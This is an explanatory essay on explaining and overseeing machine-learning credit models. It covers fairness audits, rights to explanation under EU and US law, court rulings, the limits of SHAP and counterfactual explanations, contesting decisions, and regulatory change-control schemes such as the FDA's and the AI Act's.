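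In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) trained 5,000 models for each combination of dataset and model type, using random parts of the same 3,000 records. The gap in selection rates often differed by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually differed by less than five. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) compares between 250 and 464 models per dataset, with different inputs and settings, and also often finds models with similar accuracy but meaningfully smaller gaps.

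Sceptics in the financial industry object that such a search has no natural end, since the next model might always be better. Hays and colleagues answer with a stopping rule. The lender first decides how much a one-point reduction in the gap is worth compared with the cost of training a model, then keeps training until the expected improvement from one more model no longer justifies that cost.

If the lender has trained 59 models by the same random procedure, the chance that the 60th will have the smallest gap is 1 in 60. If the smallest gap so far is 4 points, the next model can reduce it by at most 4, so the expected improvement is at most 4/60, or about 0.07 points. The actual rule uses a more cautious bound that holds with a chosen confidence, such as 95%, however long the search lasts. In the experiments, the gain per additional model was hundredths of a percentage point after about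 60 models, and in several cases it was extremely small after fewer than 10.

The lender still has to test the chosen model on new data, because the model that looks best in a search does so partly by chance. If 60 models all had a true gap of 12.7 points, with independent measurement errors as large as those in the audit of f₁, the smallest measured gap would be about 8 points. Hays and colleagues handle this with an assumption about how this effect behaves as the search continues, which the lender might not be able to check.

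They also expect less variation, and so smaller gains, in industry, where lenders may train on hundreds of thousands of records. Their rule covers only repetitions of one fixed random procedure, so it cannot rule out that a different set of inputs or a better definition of default would reduce the gap further. The search also has to start again when the data change.

### The data an audit needs

All of these measures require knowing who belongs to which group. The lender may know its borrowers' ages but not their ethnicity, especially if it avoided collecting this information to prevent discrimination. American mortgage records, however, include race, ethnicity and sex, which allowed Zhang and Chu to audit mortgage models for gaps in all three even though the models received none of them as inputs.

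Some auditors guess the missing trait from other data, which can make a gap look smaller or larger than it is. In the example of the two city districts, the lender refused 34% of group A and 16% of group B, a gap of 18 points. Suppose an auditor guesses group membership from surnames and is right 80% of the time, regardless of where people live. The auditor would then measure refusal rates of 30.4% and 19.6%, a gap of 10.8 points. Guessing from the district is also right 80% of the time, but it amounts to comparing the north with the south, which gives a gap of 30 points. An auditor who has the true ethnicity of even a random sample of applicants can measure these errors and correct for them.

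Error rates measured for small groups, such as young self-employed women, are also imprecise. The lender could make them more precise by pooling held-out loans from several quarters, but if each quarter had its own model, the result would be an average across those models, not the error rate of the one now in use.

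## What the person affected by a decision is owed

The applicant whom f₁ refused in March with a score of 0.23 has different questions from an auditor. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes contesting a past decision as possibly wrong from recourse, which means getting a better result next time. Both differ from justifying the use of a model for everyone. Meta-level explanations mainly serve that wider justification, but the law increasingly entitles the applicant to some information about their own case.

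### Rights to an explanation

| Rule | When it applies | What the person can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU data protection law), Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved, human intervention, and a chance to state a view and contest the decision |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and its effects on the decision |
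| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on a listed high-risk system that the person believes has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights | An explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision |
| US Regulation B | A refusal of credit | The specific main reasons for the refusal |

The Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, covers more decisions than the GDPR. Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that the directive applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing. The lender therefore could not avoid it by having a loan officer approve each of f₁'s refusals.

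The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. The date may matter little to borrowers, because the article applies only where no other EU law already grants the same right, and Górski concludes that it therefore does not cover credit scoring. The article is more relevant to job applicants rejected by a model.

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the lender to tell the applicant the main factors behind the decision, not just that their score was too poor. The lender need not explain how each factor counted against the applicant. For points-based scoring, the official commentary suggests choosing the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who narrowly passed. A neural network doesn't award separate points for each factor, so the lender would first need a method such as SHAP to divide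 up the score.

Reporting average influence would not meet the American requirement. Missed payments may matter most across all applicants, but giving them as the reason would be false for an applicant who had never missed one. The two newer EU rules also seem to concern the individual case, since one refers to the effects on the decision and the other to the decision's main elements.

Accuracy or bias figures alone do not satisfy any of the four rules, but they can be part of an answer that does. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from EU guidelines on the GDPR, in which a lender tells a rejected applicant that it regularly tests its scoring to keep it fair, effective and unbiased.

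### What the courts have required

In the leading EU case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the automated assessment.

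An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought CK needed the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check these, the agency would also have had to list scores it produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), by contrast, the CJEU, the EU's highest court, held that CK had a right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and of the result in her case. The explanation must cover the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The court reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

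The court added that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, such as "with £3,000 more income, you would have received the loan".

After this judgment, disclosing only the average influence of each factor is unlikely to satisfy the GDPR. Górski reports that earlier rulings by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, in 2023, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required companies to disclose only the aggregate weights of the factors. In an earlier case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the CJEU's Advocate General had wanted both aggregate weights and reasons for the individual result.

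German courts had long let SCHUFA keep its weights secret. A regional court, LG Bayreuth (2025), noted that a 2014 ruling had treated the weights as trade secrets, so the public knew only general facts, such as that defaults and frequent changes of address lower a score. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected this blanket claim of trade secrecy in four judgments dated 21 October 2026. Under those judgments, if a score decided whether a bank or shop would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed these ratings against each other.

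SCHUFA still won all four appeals. The cases return to a court in Dresden, which must examine each score individually, and the claimants must rewrite two requests that were too vague. The judges also questioned whether the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court likewise applies the right only where there is an actual automated decision, according to a ruling published on gesetzefinden.at (2026). It accepts that there is one if a score played a decisive role in someone else's decision.

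The German standard would be hard for the lender to meet. A points-based scorecard gives each type of data a fixed weight, but in a neural network the effect of missed payments depends on the applicant's income, debts and other data. The lender would have to estimate how much each input contributed to the applicant's score, and different versions of the Shapley calculation can give different estimates.

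### What a general account offers one applicant

Huang and Grote explain why an individual might still benefit from a general account. A model's reliability depends on its track record, which takes statistical expertise to assess. They therefore propose a division of labour like the one behind public trust in science, in which experts validate and monitor the model and the public receives assurance that this work meets proper standards. The operator has to prove that its model is reliable, whereas a person contesting a decision has to find the error themselves.

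Some of the philosophers they discuss go further and object to a broad right to explanation. One objection is that such a right would hold algorithms to a higher standard than public agencies and service companies usually meet. Another is that laypeople often lack the knowledge of statistics and of the subject needed to interpret the explanation.

General figures can also help the refused applicant understand their own position. If f₁ is calibrated, 77% of people with a score of 0.23 would repay. The lender expects most of them to repay but refuses them because it does not accept a default risk above 20%. The applicant can then decide whether to challenge the estimate of 0.23 or the policy behind the threshold.

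A general account can also reveal a badly chosen target. Huang and Grote mention a health care model that predicted patients' costs as a substitute for their needs. Even a perfect explanation of how the model predicted one patient's costs might not address whether costs were the right thing to predict.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues, who are computer scientists and lawyers, take a middle position in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017). They argue that a legally required explanation mostly has to show whether and how certain factors affected an outcome. This may mean identifying the main factors, showing whether changing one would have changed the decision, or explaining why two similar cases had different outcomes. The lender could often do this by running f₁ on altered inputs, without tracing calculations through the network.

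Their argument supports explaining a model from the outside, as meta-level explanations do, but it does not support relying on averages. The lender would have to run these tests on the refused applicant's own data.

### When an explanation of one decision is informative

An explanation of a single decision can be accurate and still give the applicant almost no information. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) starts with all the models that the recipient considers possible. Learning the score of 0.23 rules out every model that would have given a different score, and the explanation then rules out every model that would have produced a different explanation. The paper defines an explanation as informative if, with positive probability, it reduces the number of patterns of predictions that the remaining models can produce on a random sample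 of other cases.

They prove that many common explanations fail this test if the model can be arbitrarily complex:

- explanations based on gradients, and counterfactual explanations, are uninformative if the recipient knows only that the model is a differentiable function;
- SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, and so are anchors, which are simple rules that describe a region where the decision rarely changes.

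For example, suppose the applicant learns from the gradient at their own data that the score falls at a rate of 0.01 per £1,000 of additional income. Another model could have the same score and slope at that point but differ almost everywhere else. The applicant therefore cannot work out from the slope what score they would get with £4,000 more income.

A counterfactual has a similar weakness. The search programs used in practice find a nearby input that would reverse the decision, but do not guarantee that it is the closest. The applicant learns that one set of inputs would have led to acceptance, but very little about any others.

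The same explanations become informative if the model is simple enough. Gradients need limited slopes and curvature, SHAP values and anchors need shallow trees, and counterfactuals need a score that cannot change too steeply.

Suppose the lender could guarantee that a £1,000 difference in income never changes the score by more than 0.01. The applicant, whose score is 0.23, could work out that with £4,000 more income the score would be between 0.19 and 0.27. If the lender adds that £5,000 more would have led to acceptance, the score at that income is at most 0.20. The score with £4,000 more is then at most 0.21, which narrows the range to between 0.19 and 0.21.

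Günther and colleagues therefore suggest accompanying explanations with information about the model's robustness or stability. This information describes the model as a whole, but it makes the explanation of a single decision more useful. A lender that limits the steepness of its network during training can give each applicant a more informative explanation than a lender that does not.

The theorems show that an applicant cannot infer from an explanation that a credit model behaves smoothly between neighbouring applicants. More explanations would not solve this, because the results extend to any finite number of them. The theorems do not show that real credit models behave erratically.

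### Errors somewhere nearby

Contesting a decision requires evidence that this particular decision was wrong. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that common explanations cannot provide this evidence. They judge decisions by the decision maker's own standards, partly because most disputes end in negotiation and never reach a court.

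They distinguish two ways the lender's refusal could be wrong. It is normatively incorrect if the applicant would have repaid. It is epistemically incorrect if the true default risk of people with the applicant's data is at most 20%, so that the lender's own policy would have required approval. A refusal can be normatively incorrect without being epistemically incorrect, since a true risk of 23% is above the lender's limit but most people with that risk repay.

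An explanation that conflicts with common sense can raise suspicion. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three such conflicts and assume in each case that common sense is right.

In one conflict, a counterfactual shows that an almost identical applicant would have received the loan. If two people this similar deserve the same decision, f₁ must have treated one of them wrongly. But the mistake may be approving the hypothetical applicant rather than refusing the real one. Sharp boundaries can also be legitimate, for example between applicants aged 17 and 18.

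Another conflict involves LIME, a method that fits a linear formula to the scores the model f₁ gives to slightly altered versions of an applicant. The formula may imply that a higher income raises the risk of default when it should lower that risk. The wrong direction could come from the formula rather than from f₁. This can be ruled out only if the mean squared gap between the formula and f₁ is smaller than the variance that the income term contributes to the formula.

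If the formula adds 0.002 to the score per £1,000 and the altered incomes have a standard deviation of £5,000, the income term has a standard deviation of 0.01 and a variance of 0.0001. The mean squared gap must be below 0.0001. Even if it is, the applicant has shown only that some score nearby is inaccurate. That score could be 0.35 when it should be 0.32, which would not affect any decision.

The last conflict involves an anchor. Suppose f₁ refuses 95% of nearby profiles with less than six months in the current job, and the applicant argues that anyone with no missed payments and low debts deserves approval. If more than 5% of all nearby profiles have less than six months in the job, no missed payments and low debts, f₁ must refuse some profiles that deserve approval by that standard, though not necessarily the applicant's own.

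Almost every model makes some mistakes, so none of these findings obliges the lender to change its decision. But they can give the applicant a reason to ask for a closer look.

### Disagreement among equally good models

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. The first is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the lender trains 20 models by the same procedure and on the same data as f₁, and 7 approve this applicant's loan while 13 refuse it.

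On the applicant's recorded data, only one decision can be epistemically correct. If it is refusal, the 7 approving models are wrong, which is 35% of them. If it is approval, the 13 refusing models are wrong, which is 65%. Without knowing which decision is correct, the lender can therefore estimate that

chance of error ≥ min(7/20, 13/20) = 35%.

This bound assumes that the applicant's data are correct and that the deployed model is a random draw from the same procedure. It also assumes that the lender has no good reason to think the deployed model is better than the others. The lender must choose the 20 models without looking at the applicant's data, or it could select models that happen to agree.

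The estimate is also imprecise with so few models. If 7 of 20 approve, a 95% interval for the share of approvals among all such models runs from about 18% to 57%, so the bound could be anywhere from 18% to 50%. The estimate is also too low on average. For example, if the true split is even and there are only two models, they would agree half the time and give an estimate of zero, so the average estimate would be 25% instead of 50%.

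The 35% is how often the lender's training procedure would produce a model that is wrong about this applicant, not the probability that the existing refusal is wrong. If refusal is correct, f₁ was right, and the lender would have made a mistake only by deploying one of the other seven models. A majority vote would also refuse the loan. This kind of disagreement is therefore a strong reason for a human to review the case, but a weaker reason to grant the loan automatically.

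A decision with a bound of zero can still be wrong, because all 20 models may have learned the same error from the loan records.

The applicant would also benefit from seeing the scores. If they all lie between 0.18 and 0.22, the models give similar estimates of the risk, and the applicant is close to the threshold. If they range from 0.05 to 0.50, the models' estimates are unreliable for people like this applicant, and more information about such people could make a large difference.

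### Wrong data and overlooked evidence

An applicant can have a stronger case when the data are incorrect. Suppose the lender's records include three missed payments that belong to someone else with the same name. If the lender's model, f₁, gives a score of 0.12 without them, its score favors approval. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the decision is epistemically incorrect in this case, provided f₁ is right about the corrected data. The lender can hardly dispute that f₁ is right while it continues to rely on it.

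To find such an error, the applicant has to see all the data the lender used, not just what they entered in the application. They also need to know how f₁ would have scored the corrected data. If the lender has already replaced f₁ with f₂, it can tell them this only if it has kept f₁.

A counterfactual would be an inefficient way to find the mistake, as Huang and Grote observe about data errors in general. The lender's software might report that £3,000 more income would have been enough, without mentioning missed payments. Huang and Grote propose letting applicants choose a limited number of changes to test. These tests would not reveal how f₁ works as a whole, but an applicant who suspects a particular error needs only one relevant answer.

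Evidence that the model never considered can also matter. The applicant might show that they missed payments during a stay in hospital, or that they have just signed a permanent employment contract. Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that using more evidence does not increase the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions, as long as the predictions are optimal both before and after the evidence is added.

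As stated, however, the theorem is guaranteed to hold only at a threshold of 0.5, where both kinds of mistake cost the same. The lender's threshold of 0.20 implies that a default costs it four times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 15% risk of default. The lender approves them all and is wrong about 15 on average. New evidence then shows that 50 of them have a 5% risk and 50 have a 25% risk. The lender now refuses the riskier group, of whom 37.5 would have repaid, and approves the others, of whom 2.5 default. It is now wrong about 40 people instead of 15.

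The new decisions are still better by the lender's own standard. If a wrongful refusal costs one unit and a default costs four, the total cost falls from 60 to 47.5. More evidence can therefore improve a lender's decisions and still lead it to refuse more people who would have repaid. But an applicant with favourable evidence still has a good case, because the lender's policy requires approval if that evidence lowers their risk below 20%.

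In practice, f₁ cannot use evidence for which it has no input. The applicant must therefore persuade a loan officer that a hospital stay makes the missed payments less relevant, and the loan officer has no model to calculate how much less. The applicant and the lender may also disagree about what counts as proof.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three kinds of evidence. The right to express a view could include submitting new facts, and the preamble calls for measures to correct inaccurate data and minimise errors. The argument is strongest for the applicant's own data, which the GDPR already lets people see. A right to learn how many alternative models disagree would go further than the CJEU required in CK's case.

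They also acknowledge the burden on the lender, which would have to train several models that all meet its standards for accuracy and fairness, answer queries that could reveal proprietary information, and read whatever applicants submit. They reply that it may be questionable for a lender to automate decisions at all if it cannot support people in contesting them. A lender could reduce the work by training the 20 models once per quarter and using them for every applicant who complains.

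### Advice after retraining

Counterfactual explanations are most popular as advice. Suppose the lender tells the applicant in March that £3,000 more income would lower their score from 0.23 to 0.20, just enough for approval. The applicant finds a better-paid job and applies again in July. By then the lender has replaced f₁ with f₂, and might refuse them again because their new score is 0.21.

The advice is fragile because a counterfactual describes the smallest change that would reverse the decision, so an applicant who follows it ends up right at the threshold. If retraining is equally likely to raise or lower scores there, the advice will fail about half the time. Retraining changes far fewer decisions overall (5.0% in Watson-Daniels and colleagues' credit data) because most applicants are not so close to the threshold.

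The lender could add a safety margin. If retraining shifts scores near the threshold by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.02, aiming for 0.167 instead of 0.20 would reduce the failure rate to about 5%. At 0.01 per £1,000, the applicant would then need £6,300 more income instead of £3,000, and some applicants would turn out not to have needed the extra income. The margin may also be too small if a recession raises everyone's scores.

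Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju offer a more systematic method in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021). Their algorithm looks for a change that would still lead to approval under the least favourable model within a set distance of the current one. The lender has to choose that distance, and the protection no longer applies if retraining changes the model by more.

Advice can stop working because people follow it. Suppose the lender tells thousands of people to close unused credit cards, but closing them has no effect on whether people repay. In the old data, having few cards may have been a sign of a careful borrower. Once everyone follows the advice, having few cards no longer distinguishes careful borrowers, so the retrained model gives it less weight. König and colleagues analyse this effect in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) and recommend advising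 people to change only things that make them more likely to repay.

A simpler solution would be for the lender to guarantee approval for a year to anyone who makes the recommended change, whatever the new model predicts. It would occasionally lend to someone whom f₂ classifies as too risky, but applicants could plan with confidence.

After retraining replaces f₁, the March counterfactual still explains why f₁ refused the applicant, and the applicant can still use it to contest that decision. But the applicant can no longer rely on it to predict what the lender will do next.

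### Explanation or justification

Górski objects to technical explanations more fundamentally, on the grounds that methods such as SHAP and LIME describe how a system arrived at a result, whereas a consumer needs reasons that justify it. The parties to a court case expect the judge to give the relevant facts, the applicable law and an argument that connects them, not a description of the judge's brain activity. A judge also cannot justify a ruling simply by noting that an expert reached the same conclusion, and Górski thinks that a bank should likewise not be able to justify a decision simply by citing a credit score.

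Such a justification might explain to the refused applicant that the lender's policy excludes anyone with a default risk above 20%, why the lender considers missed payments relevant, and how the applicant's own payments led to the refusal. Górski cites studies in which lawyers struggled to understand technical explanations, and warns that average weights can mislead. Income may have half the total weight in a model even though credit history decided a particular case.

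The main danger is that a justification can be convincing without being true. A loan officer could write a sensible argument about missed payments even if f₁'s score had depended mostly on the applicant's postcode. The CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", so a justification that leaves out how the score was produced would not be enough. CK's case shows that this risk is real, since the information she received did not match the assessment that had led to her being denied the contract.

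Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications, with a set of logical rules to keep them accurate. But a language model can produce a plausible argument for almost any decision, so this could make the problem worse without a reliable check against f₁. The lender would need to test each stated reason, for instance by removing the missed payments from the applicant's data and checking whether f₁ then approves the loan.

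Critics of the right to explanation would object that Górski's standard is too demanding, because even human institutions do not give such detailed reasons for every decision. The standard is easier to defend for loans than for film recommendations, because EU law already gives borrowers a right to an explanation.

There is little evidence about which explanations lawyers consider adequate. State and colleagues contacted about 30 GDPR experts, received nine completed questionnaires and conducted six interviews. The experts were asked to imagine advising a bank that used a model with an accuracy of 81.5%. Each expert saw a chart of average SHAP values and two of three explanations of a single decision: SHAP values for one customer, counterfactual examples, or a pair of rules that described the decision and how to reverse it.

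The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete, and State and colleagues could not call any of the methods compliant with the GDPR. The average SHAP values did worst, as the experts did not consider them adequate for understanding a decision, checking whether it was lawful or contesting it. The experts preferred explanations of the single decision, and a small majority thought that the counterfactual examples would help a customer contest it. But the experts considered these examples inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair.

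Whether the model had been right or wrong about the customer made little difference to the experts. Several asked for plain text instead of charts, and some suggested combining general and individual information.

The study had nine participants, too few to establish how common their views are among specialists. It also did not test every part of a meta-level explanation. The researchers gave every expert the model's accuracy and a breakdown of its errors as background, but did not ask whether this information was useful in itself. The study gives a reason not to rely on average influence when explaining a decision to a customer, but it does not show how much error rates would add to an explanation of the individual case.

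## What regulators and courts need to hold an operator to account

A regulator has to decide whether the lender should be using its model and how freely the lender may replace it every quarter. Some lawyers argue that public oversight requires only statements about purpose, data and test results.

### Reasoned transparency

Coglianese and Lehr (2019), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, distinguish two kinds of transparency for American government agencies. "Fishbowl transparency" lets the public see the information an agency holds, while "reasoned transparency" requires the agency to explain why it acted. They consider secret source code a fishbowl problem that is not specific to machine learning. An agency that buys software can require disclosure in the contract. Machine learning poses a newer problem for reasoned transparency, because publishing a model's weights would not explain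 a decision.

Their answer is that American law has never demanded so complete an explanation. What it does demand depends on the legal test.

| Legal test | When it applies | What an agency using a learned model would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive due process | Government action in general | The outcome the model predicts and the objective function it optimises |
| Procedural due process | Decisions about individuals | The same two items, the person's own input data, error rates on test data, and evidence that the system ran correctly |
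| Arbitrary-and-capricious review | Agency actions, especially new rules | Reasons for choosing that outcome and objective, replies to public comments, and evidence that the model works as intended |

Coglianese and Lehr compare a learned model to a thermometer. An inspector who penalises a business for storing food too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate and that staff used it properly. The comparison is fair as far as accuracy goes. But unlike accurate thermometers, two equally accurate credit models can disagree about the same applicant, and a model can change from one quarter to the next.

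The paper's main example from the courts is a 2011 case about beluga whales in Alaska. A federal agency had listed the whales as endangered, using a statistical model that put their risk of extinction within 100 years at 26%. Alaska objected that the agency had chosen this model from 31 candidates without explaining why. The court sided with the agency without asking why the model performed well. Its reasons were that the model fitted the observed population best, independent scientists had reviewed it, and Alaska had proposed nothing better.

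Coglianese and Lehr also cite a count of 64 cases since 1982 in which the Supreme Court applied the arbitrary-and-capricious test. The agency won more than 90% of them. This supports their prediction that courts will accept learned models. But if courts accept almost everything agencies tell them, their acceptance of a meta-level explanation would be poor evidence that it is enough for effective oversight.

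Courts have been less consistent about secrecy. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let a judge consider a COMPAS score at sentencing although its developer would not reveal how it weighted the factors. The defendant could see the list of variables and check his own answers, which the court thought was enough. A year later, a federal court in Texas reviewed a secret scoring system that Houston's schools used as a basis for dismissing teachers. It held that a jury could find the secrecy incompatible with due process because the teachers could not verify their scores. Coglianese and Lehr suggest that a judge could examine protected code in private when the reasons for a decision depend on it.

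All of these duties bind public bodies. A private lender has to give reasons only where a specific law requires them.

### What reasons do inside an organisation

Strandburg's *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* examines how people within a decision system use each other's reasons, which a court might overlook. Large decision systems divide the work among those who set the goals, those who turn the goals into criteria, and those who apply the criteria to cases. At the lender, these are the board, the analysts and the loan officers. Each group needs explanations from the others to do its own work and to check theirs.

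Strandburg concludes that information about a model's design, function and use can still serve many of the traditional purposes of explanation. The lender's analysts can tell the board what f₁ predicts, which loans they trained it on and how they tested it. The board can then object that the loans are too old or that the definition of default is too broad.

Other purposes become harder to achieve, such as judging whether the criteria will work in unusual cases or new situations, and helping data scientists and subject experts understand each other. Suppose the lender had a written rule against lending to anyone with more than two missed payments, because missed payments suggest trouble managing debt. If the government then let all borrowers suspend payments during an emergency, a loan officer would see that the reason no longer applied. f₁ comes with no such reason, so the officer could not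 decide what to do from its error rate on past loans, and the lender would have to wait for new outcomes.

### Justifying choices to someone with power

Gillis and Simons (2019) argue in *Explanation < Justification* that explanation matters only as a means to accountability, which they understand much as Bovens does. An institution has to justify its choices, including how it developed its decision procedure and what policy or commercial aims it had. A technical account of the model is not enough, and it can distract from more important questions. For instance, explaining how f₁ combines debts and missed payments does not justify the decision to predict default instead of hardship.

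Gillis and Simons also hold that accountability has value beyond its good effects. A king who fears rebellion may govern more carefully, but he doesn't owe his subjects an account of what he does, as powerful institutions in a democracy do. Gillis and Simons extend this duty to companies whose rules shape public life. They want the justification to go mainly to regulators with the necessary information and resources, since an isolated individual has little of either.

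Edwards and Veale worry that a right to explanation could create a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive information but still cannot get a remedy. They compare this to the consent people give online without meaningful choice. They think the history of finance and credit shows that rights to information do not necessarily lead to just outcomes. They would rather empower regulators and civil society groups to review the accuracy, bias and integrity of whole systems.

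None of these writers thinks that overseers mainly need an account of the weights. They differ over how much an overseer should demand, for example about the four-to-one cost ratio behind the lender's threshold. If a government agency chose this ratio, Coglianese and Lehr would expect the agency to state the trade-off and argue that its legal powers allow it, and a court would intervene only if the agency had made a clear error. Gillis and Simons would want the lender to defend the ratio itself before a body that could reject it. Edwards and Veale ask whether anyone has the access and means to test the lender's answer.

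Strandburg's objection would remain even with a powerful and well-funded regulator, because nobody could predict how f₁ would treat a new kind of case.

Coglianese and Lehr are right that a lender can give reasons for its choices without understanding the network. But their argument depends heavily on validation, and validation results apply only to the model the lender tested. An overseer therefore also needs a rule for what happens when that model changes.

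### Approving changes in advance

Edwards and Veale mention a proposal for "an FDA for algorithms". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has since developed one of the most detailed schemes for models that change. It regulates software that counts as a medical device, and a manufacturer generally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Frequent retraining would be impractical if each retraining needed a new application.

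A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA authorise specified changes before the manufacturer makes them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan contain three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The version reissued in August 2025 recommends the same three parts.

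Under the 2024 text, the process works as follows:

1. The manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes. It might plan to retrain on new data of the same type, accept images from additional cameras, or improve results for patients about whom it previously had too little data. The intended use of the device has to stay the same.
2. For each change, it states how it will collect data, what will trigger retraining, which parts of the model may change, and what results the new model must achieve. Test data must be separate from training data and should generally come from different sites.
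3. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device and authorises both.
4. After retraining, the manufacturer tests the new model against the original version and the most recent one.
5. If the model passes, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. It updates the labelling, informs users as the plan requires, and keeps the evidence in its own records. If the model fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it records this and does not make the change.
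6. A significant change outside the plan, or a planned change made by a different method, probably needs a new application. The FDA can respond to violations with measures such as seizure or a court injunction.

Step 4 compares each new version with the original model, which prevents gradual decline. Suppose the rule instead allowed each version's emergency detection rate to be up to two percentage points lower than the previous version's. After five updates, the rate could fall from 90% to 80% without any update breaking the rule. A two-point limit measured from the original would keep the rate from falling below 88%.

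In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the software to reduce false alarms but must keep its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) within a set margin of the original. Suppose the original sensitivity is known to be 90% and the margin is three points. If the new model detects 270 of 300 emergencies, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% interval starts at about 86.6%, so the manufacturer has not shown that the true sensitivity is above 87%. If it detects 900 of 1,000, the interval starts at about 88.1% and the model passes.

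In the same example, a retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer still needs a new application to advertise this improvement, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions of a future state. In another example, the plan covers retraining ventilator software for a group of patients, but the manufacturer has to use a different standard for what counts as a correct answer, so it also needs a new application.

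Under this scheme, the FDA authorises a procedure and requires a test of each new model, so it does not have to accept a promise that all future models will be good. This avoids the problem faced by a lender with 12,000 loans, which cannot certify the models its algorithm will produce.

But the FDA does not review each test result before the new model goes into use. The manufacturer runs the tests, judges the results and keeps the records, so the scheme depends on honest record-keeping and later inspections. Repeated attempts also raise the chance that a model passes by luck. If a model exactly at the permitted limit has a 2.5% chance of passing, and a manufacturer tests ten such models independently, there is a 22% chance that at least one passes. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent repeated use of the same test data from biasing the results, but it leaves the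 method to them.

Other countries may adopt similar schemes. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised a document on how to do so. Devices built on generative AI are harder to fit into a change control plan, because fine-tuning a language model for one task can change its behaviour on others that the plan does not cover. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper to seek views on how to evaluate such devices before they reach the market and monitor them afterwards.

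### The AI Act's duties on providers

The EU's AI Act applies a similar idea to a wider range of systems, including credit scoring, which it lists as high-risk. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) summarises the duties of the provider, the organisation that develops a system or has it developed. Article 11 and Annex IV require technical documentation of the system's design, logic, parameters and performance. Articles 13 and 14 require instructions that state the system's purpose and limits, help users interpret its output and allow human oversight. Article 86 gives individuals a separate right to an explanation.

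Article 15 also requires a high-risk system to be accurate enough for its purpose and its instructions to declare its accuracy. The Act sets no general minimum level of accuracy. For systems that keep learning in use, Article 15 requires providers to address feedback loops like the one between the lender's approvals and its later training data.

Retraining requires a new assessment if it amounts to a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. For a system that continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications. The lender could therefore document its quarterly retraining, fixed inputs and pass marks once, and avoid repeating the whole assessment every three months.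 Adding applicants' social media posts as an input would probably fall outside that plan.

The main difference from the American scheme is that, for credit scoring, no outside body has to examine the lender's plan before it takes effect, because the provider carries out the assessment itself. Authorities can demand the documentation later, and providers must keep it for ten years.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for credit scoring and the other uses it lists, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

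### Scoring explanation methods against the Act

Sovrano and colleagues rated ten explanation methods that a provider might use when it has to document its system's logic. They scored each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether an explanation leaves out influential factors and whether small changes in the input alter it. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers checked them against the literature and changed every one. They weighted each property by whether they read the Act as requiring it fully, partly or preferably, and combined the results into a score between 0 and 1.

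SHAP scores 0.76 for the documentation duty, the average of its scores for faithfulness to the model, robustness and detail. Each of these is the mean rating divided by 5. SHAP's ratings are 5, 5 and 3 for faithfulness (0.87), 4 and 4 for robustness (0.80), and 3 for detail (0.60). The table shows the best methods for the two sets of duties on providers.

| Duty | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
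| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | Partial dependence plots, 0.70 |
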